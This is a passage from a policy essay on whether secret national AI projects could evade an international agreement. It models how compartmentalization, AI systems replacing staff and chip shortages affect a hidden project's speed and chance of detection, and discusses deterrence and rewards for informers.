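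The pessimistic estimate may also apply less to a hidden team while an agreement is in force. It assumes that leading models get larger every year, so each realistic experiment needs more computing power. If the agreement stopped that growth, a hidden team could keep experimenting on models of the same size, and its chips would not fall further behind what those experiments need.

### AI systems in place of staff

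Using AI systems to do the research would ease a hidden project's shortage of experts and reduce the number of people who could reveal it. Scher argues that a hidden project needs both human experts and compute until AI systems can do this work, and only compute after that. The date of an agreement therefore matters, because if governments sign one after such systems are widely available, a hidden team could start with a copy. But these systems also run on chips, so replacing staff with them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

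Most of the 2026 evidence on this comes from AI companies. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold gain, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in a test of research decisions, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. The companies also report low success rates on complex debugging problems.

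In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share therefore can't have been more than 1 percent at the start, but we can't tell from the growth figure how large it is now.

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating if human staff and training compute stopped growing. A hidden team that couldn't add people or chips without attracting attention would face similar limits. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

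The reported fourfold gain came over about 16 points, or 9 percent per point, and less if the gain is exaggerated. On these figures, a hidden team with a fixed number of chips and people could not yet rely on its AI systems to keep its progress from slowing. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### An illustrative model of speed and detection

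A simple model with invented inputs can show how slower research affects the chance of discovery. Suppose an open project spends 60 percent of its time on experiments and the other 40 percent on coordination, which includes meetings, requests for information and waiting for answers.

If walls between groups double the coordination time, the project takes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 times as long as the open project. Its speed, s, is 1/1.4, or about 0.71 of the open project's speed. If a quarter of its experiments also repeat another group's work, it has to spend 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 on experiments to get the same useful results. The total is then 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and s falls to 0.625. That quarter should include only the extra repetition the walls cause, because open teams repeat some work too.

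Next, let T be the number of years the open project would need, so that the hidden one needs T/s. Let h be the rate at which outsiders discover such projects, which stays constant from year to year. The chance of finishing unseen is:

e^(−hT/s)

If h is 0.2, outsiders have about an 18 percent chance of finding the project in its first year. If T is two years, a project without compartments has a 67 percent chance of finishing undetected. A compartmentalized project working at 0.625 times that speed needs 3.2 years, which lowers its chance to 53 percent.

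The sponsor would presumably build walls to make discovery less likely, so h should fall too. But the chance of finishing undetected depends on h divided by s, so walls help concealment only if they cut h by a larger proportion than they cut s. In this example they cut s by 37.5 percent, so they help only if h falls below 0.125. The chance of finishing undetected rises to 73 percent if h is 0.1, but is 62 percent if h is 0.15, which is worse than having no walls.

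That requirement may be hard to meet. Compartmentalization limits what an informer or spy can reveal, but it doesn't hide a data center. Suppose half of the original detection rate comes from people and half from chips, buildings and electricity. Compartmentalization would then have to remove more than three quarters of the risk from people to break even.

Replacing staff with AI systems might achieve more. If it cut the risk from people by nine tenths and left the physical risk unchanged, h would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. The project could then lose up to 45 percent of its speed without reducing its chance of finishing unseen.

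### Changing the inputs

The results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Case | T (years) | h | s | Years needed | Chance of finishing unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Coordination time doubles | 2 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 57% |
| Duplicated experiments as well | 2 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 3.2 | 53% |
| Same walls, detection rate halved | 2 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 3.2 | 73% |
| Same walls, detection rate doubled | 2 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 3.2 | 28% |
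| Same walls, too few chips | 5 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 8.0 | 20% |

In the last case, a shortage of chips means that even a team without compartmentalization would need five years. The shortage reduces the project's chance of finishing undetected more than compartmentalization does. Even without compartmentalization, that chance would be only 37 percent.

The loss also depends on how much of the project's time goes to coordination and how much secrecy slows that coordination. If AI agents handled most of the coordination, so that it took 10 percent of the time instead of 40, doubling coordination time would reduce speed only to 0.91 of normal. At the original 40 percent share, if the project followed something like the strictest of RAND's five security levels and coordination took three times as long, speed would fall to 0.56 of normal even without duplicated experiments.

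Letting experiments run while people wait for answers would also reduce the slowdown. If the two overlapped completely, the open project would take 0.6 units of time, and the compartmentalized project with duplicated experiments would take 0.8. The compartmentalized project would then run at 0.75 times the open project's speed, instead of 0.625.

The model leaves out some of the most important possibilities. It assumes compartmentalization only delays a project, but a team might also miss an idea and never finish. It assumes the detection rate stays constant, but a project might be easiest to find when it is buying chips or after it has grown. It also assumes that every project would succeed given enough time. Finally, it assumes that discovery would end a project, but South Africa continued its nuclear program after foreign governments found its test site.

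It also matters who discovers the project. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project even if the American public doesn't. The model's detection rate should count only discovery by people who could stop the project and would want to.

### Whether the project is worth starting

A penalty too small to stop a project might still deter a government from starting it. Suppose the sponsor values success at 100 units and would lose 150 if other countries discovered the project and imposed sanctions. With a 67 percent chance of finishing unseen, the sponsor expects to gain about 18 units and would go ahead. With a 53 percent chance, it expects to lose about 18 and would not start, even though the project could still succeed.

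However, a sponsor that understood this would not compartmentalize if doing so made its position worse. It could let its researchers share everything and accept that any one of them could reveal the whole project. Compartmentalization can therefore deter a careful sponsor only if working without it is also too risky. A careless sponsor might compartmentalize even when doing so makes its position worse.

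Governments enforcing an agreement can lengthen T by controlling chips and raise h by improving detection. In the formula, doubling either one has the same effect on the chance of finishing unseen as halving the project's speed. Inspectors therefore don't need secrecy to slow research very much if they can keep a hidden project short of compute.

Rewards for informers would raise h directly. Scher models these on a US financial regulator's whistleblower program, which pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project might never pay a fine, so the countries enforcing the agreement would probably have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informers and their families, which may matter more than money to a researcher whose own government runs the project.
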